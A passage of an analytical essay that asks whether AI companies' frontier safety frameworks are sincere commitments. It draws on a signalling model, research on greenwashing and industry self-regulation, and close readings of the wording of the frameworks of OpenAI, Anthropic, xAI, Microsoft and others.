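With hedged wording, the company would come out ahead even if it were certain to reach the threshold, since 50 is more than 30. The right to rewrite the pledge would help it nearly as much. In the last row, an insincere company publishes the pledge and then keeps it, because it would lose too much by breaking it. A regulator might be happy with that. The company behaves this way only if L exceeds c/p, which is 800 in this example. California's maximum fine, which The Midas Project gives as $1 million per violation, would raise L from 300 to 301.

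The signalling model assumes that everyone can tell when an AI system has reached the threshold, but the company runs and interprets the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The Midas Project notes that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Still, the more a company would lose by pausing, the more tempting it becomes to conclude from an ambiguous test that the system is below the threshold, and outsiders would struggle to catch that kind of breach.

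### How much each observation should count

Any evidence, including a weak plan, bears on a company's sincerity only as far as sincere and insincere companies differ in how likely they are to produce it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a sincere company would produce the evidence divided by the probability that an insincere one would. Multiplying the prior odds of sincerity by this ratio gives the new odds.

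The probabilities below are illustrative guesses, and the last column starts from even odds each time.

| Observation | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Ratio | New probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge uses hedged wording | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 47% |
| The company makes a costly pause with no outside pressure to do so | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| The company pauses after a public embarrassment | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 60% |
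| The company releases a model without a safeguard its policy required | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 14% |
| The company does not pause, and its policy did not require it to | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Hedged wording is weak evidence that a safety document is positioning, because lawyers advise sincere companies to hedge too. A costly pause is strong evidence that the document is a plan, and would raise even a sceptic's estimate that it is one from 20% to 60%. The strength of this evidence depends on why the company paused. OpenAI paused some training runs for two weeks in 2026 after a security incident. A company interested only in its image would also have had a reason to stop then, so this pause is weaker evidence.

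Critics can go wrong by counting the same evidence repeatedly. If a framework contains ten hedged phrases, one cautious legal department may have written them all, in which case the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. Treating each phrase as separate evidence would multiply the odds of sincerity by 0.89 ten times, cutting its probability from 50% to about 25%. Defenders can make the same mistake with ten reassuring posts from one communications team.

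People will disagree about the numbers, but writing them down makes clear what they disagree about. Someone who thinks a pause proves little must believe that insincere companies would often pause, and can then explain why.

### The prediction that companies will drop inconvenient policies

Some critics think a company's sincerity hardly matters, because competition will decide what it does. Hermle and Leicht made this case in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (July 2024). Staying among the leading developers takes enormous computing power, and most of the money for it comes from profit-driven technology companies. Hermle and Leicht argued that these backers would be imprudent to spend billions on a model that its developer might withhold for altruistic reasons, when they could fund a less cautious rival or build their own. On this view, even a company that starts out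 devoted to safety must behave like a profit maximiser or lose its place to one that does.

Since no outsider can make a company keep a voluntary policy, Hermle and Leicht concluded that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They added that a company interested only in profit would still have reason to publish one, because doing so eases the pressure for regulation and lets the industry frame the debate. In the terms of the model above, b is positive, c grows with every round of investment, and L is small.

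Their evidence that L is small was Meta, which at the time had published no such policy and seemed to have suffered neither politically nor commercially. But Meta's experience showed that a company could get away with making no promise, which is better evidence about b than about L. A company that makes a promise, recruits people on the strength of it and then breaks it might do much worse.

The Midas Project thinks the prediction has come true, citing Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026. The removal does fit, but Hermle and Leicht's argument predicts the same behaviour from sincere and insincere companies, so the correct prediction doesn't show whether Anthropic was sincere. A company that gave up a lot of money for safety but kept its investors and its place at the frontier would be evidence against the argument.

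Its premise about investors is also open to question. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have raised billions from profit-seeking investors while letting self-appointed insiders override them and decide how much profit to sacrifice. Investors have evidently accepted that risk, though they may have done so because they doubted that the insiders would ever use the power.

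The main reply to Hermle and Leicht is that L can be much larger than they supposed. Spence expected costly signals to matter most in markets where people, such as job applicants, appear too rarely to build a reputation. AI companies deal year after year with the same regulators, customers and cloud providers, who can remember a broken promise. Dropping a policy could also expose a company to claims that it misled investors or customers. And some employees joined because they believed the text, and they can harm the company by resigning, leaking documents or refusing to work on a release, without needing a regulator's approval. In the numerical example, where public embarrassment accounts for a loss of 300, these other losses would have to add another 500 before the company kept its word.

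That could happen, but it would be unwise to count on it. Patell and Guest observe that a public promise binds a state only if its audience wants to punish a breach and will still be able to. Customers may not want to punish a breach that gets them a better model sooner. Employees who own shares lose money when the company pauses. A company that expects its next model to put it far ahead may care less what its present partners will think of it. Leicht, in *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, adds that people get used to alarming test results when companies keep releasing the models anyway. If so, L could shrink as c grows.

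*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* makes a more modest defence, arguing that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's create urgency around important protections and make a pause more likely if those protections are late. That could be true even if most companies would usually break their word under enough pressure. The paper does not treat such policies as a substitute for regulation.

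### Observations that would tell the readings apart

Several kinds of evidence would have likelihood ratios well away from 1:

- A company pauses for longer than the good publicity could plausibly be worth, while a rival sells a comparable model.
- A company makes or renews an unhedged pledge when its own tests suggest that the threshold is only months away.
- A company raises the price of breaking its own promise, for instance by putting money in escrow that it forfeits if it releases a model without the safeguard, or by writing the pledge into contracts that customers can enforce.
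- Internal revenue forecasts and computing contracts allow for a pause. A company that expects to keep its pledge has to plan for the lost months, while one that doesn't would see no point in paying for the flexibility.
- A company weakens a rule shortly before the rule would have stopped a release. This is strong evidence of weak commitment, and stronger than the same edit made two years earlier, but it leaves open whether the authors meant the rule when they wrote it.

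## What research on greenwashing and other industries' pledges found

AI companies have published safety frameworks only since 2023, and few of the promises in them have fallen due. Chemical manufacturers, airlines and other businesses have made voluntary pledges for much longer, and researchers have compared many of these with what the companies did afterwards.

### Policies for show, and how some become real

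Organisations often adopt a formal policy because outsiders expect one. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that an organisation can meet those expectations without disrupting its work by keeping the policy separate from daily practice, which is known as decoupling. An AI company would be decoupled if one team maintained its safety framework and another set release dates without consulting it. Nobody would have to lie, since the people who wrote the policy may believe all of it but have no say over releases.

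A policy adopted for show can also become real, because the organisation needs people to run it and they may take it seriously. In a 2010 study, András Tilcsik described a government agency in a post-communist country that at first followed a new budgeting procedure only on paper. The staff it hired to keep up the procedure believed in it, and as their influence grew, the agency began to budget that way. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but an AI company also has to hire people to run the tests in its framework, and some of them will want the results to matter.

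### A code without penalties

The chemical industry provides a much larger test. Public opinion of chemical companies fell in the 1980s, partly because of an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that included more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it, but each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and submitted results signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

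King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether the programme made its members cleaner anyway. Some scholars expected it would, because companies would fear embarrassment in front of their peers, adopt new norms and share know-how. Others expected companies to join to improve their reputation and then make less effort.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the US government's register of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and the type of chemicals it made, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This adjusted for the higher emissions expected from large firms and from more polluting parts of the industry.

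Even on this measure, the firms in the programme at its start were dirtier than comparable firms outside it. They also improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996, by 0.045 a year on a scale where firms' relative emissions had a standard deviation of 0.8. The slower improvement is uncertain, because when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, to remove unmeasured differences between firms, the estimate still showed slower improvement but was no longer statistically significant. That comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were more confident in the weaker conclusion that membership had not made firms improve faster.

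The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. From 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the firms that had not joined. They also warn that a shared code can work as a "smoke screen" because it makes careful and careless firms look alike.

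In signalling theory, joining was a weak signal of good conduct because it required little of firms and the dirtiest ones had the most to gain. The same caution applies to the AI companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks.

The programme later became stricter. In 2002 the industry answered the criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credits this research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. King adds that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have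 third parties check compliance.

### Targets with a date

Responsible Care set no required amount for emissions cuts, so nobody could say that a company had fallen short. Climate targets usually contain a number and a year, which makes them easier to check, though companies can still stop mentioning them. Finnair, Finland's national airline, had a target for 2020 but did not mention it in its financial statements when the year arrived. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the airline had set two new targets instead, for 2025 and 2045.

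Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, found that this was common. They studied 1,041 firms that had reported a 2020 target to CDP, the largest database of corporate climate disclosures. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's emissions from its own operations or its purchased energy. They counted a target as "disappeared" if the firm had not yet met it and stopped reporting on it before the final results were due.

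| Outcome of the 2020 target | Firms | Share | Firms with a press release about the outcome | Firms with media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Most of the firms reported success, which suggests that companies don't always abandon pledges they are free to break. But the targets were modest, with an average cut of about 24%, and the pandemic lowered many firms' emissions in 2020. The firms also reported their own results, although Jiang and colleagues confirmed that those reporting success had cut emissions more than those reporting failure.

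The targets that disappeared are harder to interpret. Some firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, while others may have quietly dropped theirs because they expected to miss it. As a group, these firms cut emissions about as much as the firms that succeeded, though more of them had been behind schedule in earlier years. Jiang and colleagues could use disclosed emissions to calculate the results for firms that had promised an absolute cut, and 63% of those firms would have missed their targets. If the same share held for all 320 firms whose targets disappeared, about 290 firms missed their targets, including those that reported a failure. That is 28% of the sample and more than three times the number that reported a failure.

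Announcing a target improved a firm's environmental ratings and the tone of its media coverage. Missing the target had no detectable effect on ratings, media tone, share price or shareholder proposals, though with only 88 failures, a small penalty could have gone undetected. Jiang and colleagues call this an opportunity for a "free lunch". In the model of a pledge to pause, a company that rewrote its promise before breaking it faced an embarrassment penalty of 60. The firms whose targets disappeared seem to have faced almost none, since no news story covered any of the 320 cases.

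The three failed firms that received media coverage had all admitted missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 failed firms, of which 26 made this admission. Two of the three covered firms were Kraft Heinz and FedEx. In the days around the coverage, their shares fell about 6% and 4% relative to what the market would have predicted, and both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the press may punish firms more for admitting failure than for failing. Similarly, critics of AI frameworks can quote only the companies that publish them.

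### Whether the wording predicts the conduct

Readers of an AI safety framework often have little information beyond the text. Climate research offers some evidence on how much readers can learn from text, because companies publish both statements and emissions figures.

*Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, by Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022), examined companies that publicly supported the TCFD, a set of voluntary recommendations on disclosing climate risk. The researchers trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to classify what the companies wrote, and concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk. Bingler, Kraus and Leippold explain that companies often rearranged information they already had to fit the recommendations, and reported mainly in the categories that required the least material disclosure.

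The research group then measured vagueness directly. For *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used ClimateBERT on 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 and gave each report a score:

Cheap Talk Index = unspecific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments

Companies with a higher score did not increase their emissions faster over the whole period, but they did from 2017 to 2020, at least when the total included emissions by suppliers and customers. For emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, the link appeared in only one of two versions of the analysis. Vague wording was therefore a fairly weak warning sign, and only in some years. Bingler and colleagues also found that commitments were vaguer at companies with more bad environmental news, as we would expect if some companies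 were trying to repair their reputations.

A company with high emissions can publish more specific documents than a cleaner one. Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, used the same family of language models on the latest sustainability or annual reports of 828 US-listed firms. They labelled a report "specific" if more than 40% of its climate paragraphs described specific, verifiable actions. Among firms with the lowest direct emissions, 66% of reports met this threshold, compared with 100% among those with the highest. Hassani and colleagues had predicted that high emitters would be vaguer. They count the prediction as supported because those firms set less ambitious targets, but their figures show that high emitters' reports were more often specific.

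Size may explain much of this. Large firms emit more, face more questions and can afford better reporting departments, and specificity also rose with market value, from 69% of the smallest firms to 95% of the largest. A detailed AI framework might likewise reflect a large compliance team more than a strong intention to comply. The study compares firms' wording with their emissions, not with whether they later cut them, so it does not contradict the finding about vagueness. Hassani and colleagues also found that firms with very different emissions wrote in similar ways, probably because they copied one another.

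Outside approval did not make commitments more specific either. Companies whose climate targets were verified by the Science Based Targets initiative scored about the same on the Cheap Talk Index as those without verification. TCFD supporters scored three or four percentage points worse. Companies that large investors had singled out for sustained pressure through the Climate Action 100+ campaign scored about four to six points better. Investors who ask about progress every year may be harder to satisfy with a general statement than a verifier who judges what a company says it will do. But the campaign chose its companies, so they may have differed from the start.

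None of these studies tests whether outside checks on a company's conduct, rather than on its promises, make it keep those promises. In this research, the clearest warning sign in company documents is a target with a deadline that the company reports on for several years and then stops mentioning.

### Checking a pledge against other documents

Some pledges can't be checked against a figure such as tonnes of carbon. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, issued a statement in which 181 of them committed to "deliver value to all stakeholders", meaning workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show*, doubted that the statement was revolutionary, as observers had called it, arguing that chief executives who meant to change their companies' purpose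 would at least have consulted their boards first.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, examined whether the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose was a commitment or PR. Two years after the statement, they looked for its effects in more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies that had joined it. Most of the companies had updated their governance guidelines, but almost none had changed how they described their purpose, and a majority of the updated guidelines reaffirmed that shareholders came first. Directors' pay still followed the share price. When shareholders of 26 companies proposed steps to implement the statement, every company opposed them, and most said explicitly that joining had not required any change.

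Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the statement was mostly for show. They have strong evidence that the companies did not expect it to change anything, but weaker evidence that the companies were insincere. A company that believed it already treated its workers well would also have seen no need to amend its guidelines, and lawyers answering a shareholder proposal have good reason to play down whatever the company has promised. None of the documents show how the companies treated people, and the Roundtable's president maintained that the companies had kept their commitments.

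The method suits the study of AI companies because it doesn't require measuring risk. If a company says that its safety framework governs releases, a reader can check whether its bylaws, executive pay and investor filings are consistent with that.

### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

King and Lenox could study chemical firms because American factories had to report their toxic releases. They noted that in many industries an investigation like theirs "would be almost impossible". Nobody has an equivalent figure for the risk that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the safeguards may have worked, the danger may have been smaller than people feared, or everyone may have been lucky.

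King and Lenox's chemical study measured routine emissions rather than catastrophes. Although Bhopal had helped bring about the programme they studied, accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm. AI companies are hard to judge for the same reason. A company could keep every routine promise in its framework for years, and outsiders would still not know how it would handle the release that mattered most.

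The lack of a risk measure is a bigger obstacle to judging whether AI safety plans work than whether companies mean them. Outsiders can often find out whether a company published a promised report on time, even if they can't tell how much risk the report removed. But a study like the one by Jiang and colleagues would need promises with deadlines, and many if-then commitments fall due only when the company decides that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's roadmap goals have dates, but the company grades them itself, just as the firms in the emissions study reported their own results.

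There are also too few AI companies for this kind of statistical analysis. METR counted twelve with published policies in December 2025. The 31% disappearance rate is an average across 1,041 very different firms, not the probability that a particular AI company will drop a commitment.

A small industry may find it easier to police itself because, as King and Lenox point out, one or two members may care enough about its shared reputation to bear more than their share of the burden. Their example of success is the American nuclear power industry, whose self-regulatory body twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a member. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. But regulation also limited competition among nuclear companies, and a regulator with real power backed the industry's own rules. AI companies compete fiercely and the laws that bind them are new, so for now the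 only one of these advantages they share is being a small group.

Outside scrutiny probably reduces selective disclosure, in which a company reports its more harmless effects and leaves out the worse ones. A factory owner, for example, might publish figures for paper, water and electricity but not for the solvent that does most of the damage. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, by Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), examined 4,750 public companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. The more environmentally damaging companies disclosed less selectively, especially in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms. Marquis and Toffel had reasoned that such companies expect people to be watching and fear being caught.

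Watchdogs and journalists read AI companies' frameworks much more closely than anyone read most climate targets. The Midas Project noticed when Anthropic removed its pause commitment, so a company cannot count on dropping a promise unnoticed. Outsiders see much less of the test results that a company keeps to itself. Scrutiny can also backfire. Jiang and colleagues found that more targets disappeared in countries where environmental disclosure was mandatory, possibly because dropping a target did a company less harm than missing it in public. An AI company under close watch might likewise withdraw a demanding commitment before it had to either keep or break it.

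OpenAI and Anthropic also differ from most airlines and chemical manufacturers in that both presented safety as a reason for founding the company. Staff who joined for that reason may resist when managers want to ignore a policy, as Tilcsik's budget officials might have done. But a company with a reputation for safety also gains more from looking careful, whether or not it is.

Research on other industries is mixed on what kind of company makes voluntary pledges. Responsible Care attracted firms that were dirtier than their peers, while firms with 2020 climate targets had better environmental records than others reporting to the same database. Companies that set climate targets in later years tended to have worse records. Jiang and colleagues think some of them may have noticed that missing a target had no consequences and made promises they did not intend to keep. If AI companies behave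 the same way, publishing a framework in 2023, when almost nobody had one, was better evidence of sincerity than publishing one after it had become customary.

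## Evidence from the wording of the frameworks

In climate reporting, vague wording was a fairly weak warning sign about a company's later emissions. AI companies offer no comparable data, but researchers can read the safety frameworks closely to see what each company promised and how much discretion it kept.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), is the most thorough reading of the frameworks so far. They did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. They scored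 each company on each criterion and recorded quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

A company gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording that leaves a decision to the company, such as "we may consider", scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two more reviewed it for consistency. The four groups count equally, so Anthropic's overall score is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34%.

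| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
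| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best text from any company | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and the older industries had decades to develop their practices, so these low scores are not necessarily failing grades. The last row is more informative because it shows that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best text that any company had already published for each criterion. Other companies would find it hard to argue that such commitments can't be written down.

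It is less clear that every company could keep its commitments. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They suggest that companies outside this group may face less pressure to carry out what they write. A pledge requires little of a company whose models are nowhere near the threshold at which it applies. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

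The ranking depends heavily on scoring only the frameworks. Meta scored just above Google DeepMind in this ranking, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments on some points, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". So the company with the better-worded framework may not be doing more about safety.

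### Discretion, deferral and comparison with rivals

Most of the frameworks use discretionary wording in their clauses about pausing, where the wording matters most. xAI, for example, writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

Wording that gives a company discretion can be harder to spot than the word "may". In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it "will work with third parties to evaluate safeguards", but only if it decides that the release warrants such testing and if high-quality testing is available. Google DeepMind's text, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, introduces the conditions under which the company will treat the risk from a dangerous model as acceptable with the words "if, for example". Because the conditions are only examples, the company can accept the risk for other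 reasons without contradicting its text.

The scores don't always reflect these differences in wording. On the criterion about halting development, xAI's "may" earned 50%, the same as Meta's statement that it "will stop development". Microsoft, which wrote "we will pause development and deployment", got 25% or less. The scores presumably depend on how much detail a company gives about the circumstances, as well as how firm the commitment is. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the company hedged, and judging a particular promise requires reading the clause itself.

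Companies also promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now. They did this most often for the risk that humans lose control of a model. The median score for measures against that risk was 6%, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" for the highest level of it. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't assess a safeguard until a company describes it.

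They also gave no company more than 10% for numerical standards that safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to trick the model. METR's survey does quote a similar standard from xAI, which requires its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI also requires a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on a benchmark called MASK. Precise wording makes a promise easier to check but not necessarily demanding, since a model could be dishonest in 49% of cases and still meet this limit.

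Several companies measure risk against what rivals are doing. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it doesn't apply if a competitor's model already enables that scenario. Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

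Two problems could arise without anyone acting in bad faith. Standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a rule, since each company that relaxes its standards lowers the baseline for the rest. Conversely, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while careless ones proceed.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better for internal iteration, in which a company develops its methods as it learns, than for helping outsiders hold the company to account. They don't say which purpose the frameworks ought to serve. Their conclusion counts against treating the texts as firm promises, but it leaves open whether the companies use them, because engineers may follow a loosely worded policy or ignore a precise one.

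### Coding one framework from "allow" to "demand"

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) is a harsher assessment of a single document, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. When OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties in May 2026, it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

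The method comes from affordance theory, which began in psychology and deals with what an object makes possible for its users. In the theory's terms, a sign asking people to keep off the grass "requests", while a high wall "refuses". Coggins and colleagues applied these terms to the clauses of OpenAI's framework, asking what each clause does for the company's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

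| Term | Strength | Example from OpenAI's framework, as coded |
|---|---|---|
| Allows | Neutral | Leadership may reject the advisory group's recommendations |
| Encourages or discourages | Can be worked around | Releasing models of "medium" capability without additional safeguards is encouraged |
| Requests | Can be worked around | The board committee should oversee leadership's decisions |
| Demands | Cannot be worked around | None |
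| Refuses | Cannot be worked around | The advisory group cannot block leadership |

Coggins and colleagues also compared OpenAI's framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it prioritized evaluating only three. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's sincerity, because the list includes unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a policy on catastrophes need not cover. They also acknowledge that OpenAI tests for many other problems outside the framework.

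Some of the coding is debatable. OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational part in the work. Coggins and colleagues code this as encouraging the release of models with medium capabilities. "Allowing" seems more accurate, since removing a label that triggered no safeguards doesn't encourage a release.

Two arguments support the main finding that the framework requires nothing. The first is that the chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the advisory group, sets its resources and can make decisions without it. The second is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file".

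The second argument is that a document cannot demand anything because it is a file. By that reasoning, no policy that a company writes for itself could earn the top grade, however strict its wording. Sincere and insincere companies would all miss that grade, so missing it can't help anyone tell them apart. Coggins and colleagues also apply the argument inconsistently. They code one clause as *refusing* to let the advisory group block leadership, although by their own argument a clause in a file couldn't refuse anything.

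Their tables also don't code two of the firmest passages, the instruction to "halt further development" at the Critical level and the requirement that models at the High level "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. Including these might not have changed the verdict, because leadership still makes the final decision, but it would have shown where the weakness lies. In the second passage, "must" makes safeguards mandatory, but "sufficiently" leaves the standard to the company's judgement.

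OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risks. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but complained that the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

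For a clause to "demand" something in Coggins and colleagues' sense, someone outside management, such as a regulator, a court or a customer with a contract, would need the power to enforce it. California's law now provides fines for breaking a published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A sentence could therefore move from "request" towards "demand" without any change in its wording. The scale is useful for measuring who can enforce a promise. The paper's title is correct, but it would also be correct about almost any voluntary company policy.

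Coggins and colleagues are wrong that OpenAI's chief executive "currently co-leads" the board's safety committee, which would mean he helps supervise his own decisions. They cite OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of the committee, which named Bret Taylor as chair and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as one of three other directors leading it. In September 2024, a year before the paper, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and did not list Altman as a member. The argument about final authority still holds, because the framework gives leadership "all final decisions" and says only that the board "may" reverse them.

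### What four clauses permit when a safeguard is late

The table shows how four real clauses apply to the company in the earlier example. Its model has crossed a threshold, its safeguard is two months late, and its rival is about to release a comparable model with weaker protections.

| Clause | Wording | What the company can do | What would clearly break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm (Microsoft) | On finding a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" | Pause, or decide that its existing safeguards are sufficient | Continuing after admitting that the safeguards are insufficient |
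| Discretionary (xAI) | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Shut the system down or leave it running | Nothing |
| Competitor clause (OpenAI) | It could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | Release with weaker safeguards, if it meets the clause's conditions | Lowering the safeguards without telling the public |
| Deferred safeguard (OpenAI) | "Halt further development" until it has "specified" adequate safeguards | Resume work once it has set the standard | Continuing to develop the model before any standard exists |

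Microsoft's clause is the only one of the four that requires a pause on both development and release, and even there the company decides what "sufficiently" means. An insincere company could avoid the pause by persuading itself, or claiming to believe, that the unfinished safeguard wasn't essential. Outsiders could prove a breach only with the company's own admission or a leaked document.

OpenAI's competitor clause, which lets it lower its safeguards because of a rival, is in some ways easier to check than a firm clause with a vague trigger. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival,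 and share information to support that claim. The judgement about risk is OpenAI's own, but anyone can see whether it publicly acknowledged the change.

When evidence about rivals is poor, as it usually will be, OpenAI's wording favours keeping the safeguard, while Anthropic's leaves the company free to proceed. If OpenAI can't confirm what its rival has done, its original safeguards still apply. Under Anthropic's present policy, its duties to delay begin only when it has "clear evidence" of its own lead or "strong evidence" of its competitors' safety measures. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell and will have to use its judgement.

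Amazon promises not to release a dangerous model until it has "identified and implemented" additional safeguards. OpenAI's instruction says "specified" instead, and read alone, it would let development resume once the company had written down what the safeguards should be. But OpenAI's promise is stronger than that sentence suggests, because the same framework also requires adequate safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level. If the company set a standard and then ignored it, it would satisfy the instruction but violate this requirement.

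Another soft verb in the framework, "expect", later mattered. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document again before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level. Constantin reported later that month that OpenAI was still revising its rules. The update seems to have come too late, but OpenAI did not break a promise, because it had written only that it expected to make the update in time.

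### Why an honest company would also hedge

Anthropic offers the most developed defence of loose wording. It says in its current policy that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be needed. Earlier versions listed required controls for future models, but Anthropic came to think such lists "overly rigid". It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained and lets developers choose how to make that argument.

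Rigid rules can have drawbacks. Anthropic once required a full round of testing every three months, and found that this made its teams run frequent tests rather than more thorough ones. Strict triggers also tempt a company to interpret its results in whatever way suits it, a pressure Holden Karnofsky described under Anthropic's original policy.

Lawyers prefer "may" partly because detailed commitments can expose a company to liability. Stelling and colleagues accept that risk but reply that this exposure is the accountability a framework is supposed to provide. Their reply is a fair answer to someone who wants enforceable promises, but it doesn't show that a company that took its lawyers' advice was insincere.

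The scores offer some support for the defence from uncertainty. If companies hedge because the science is young, they should write most precisely about the subjects people understand best, and broadly they do. The best score was 74% for measures to prevent model theft, which can draw on ordinary computer security, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse and 30% for measures against loss of control.

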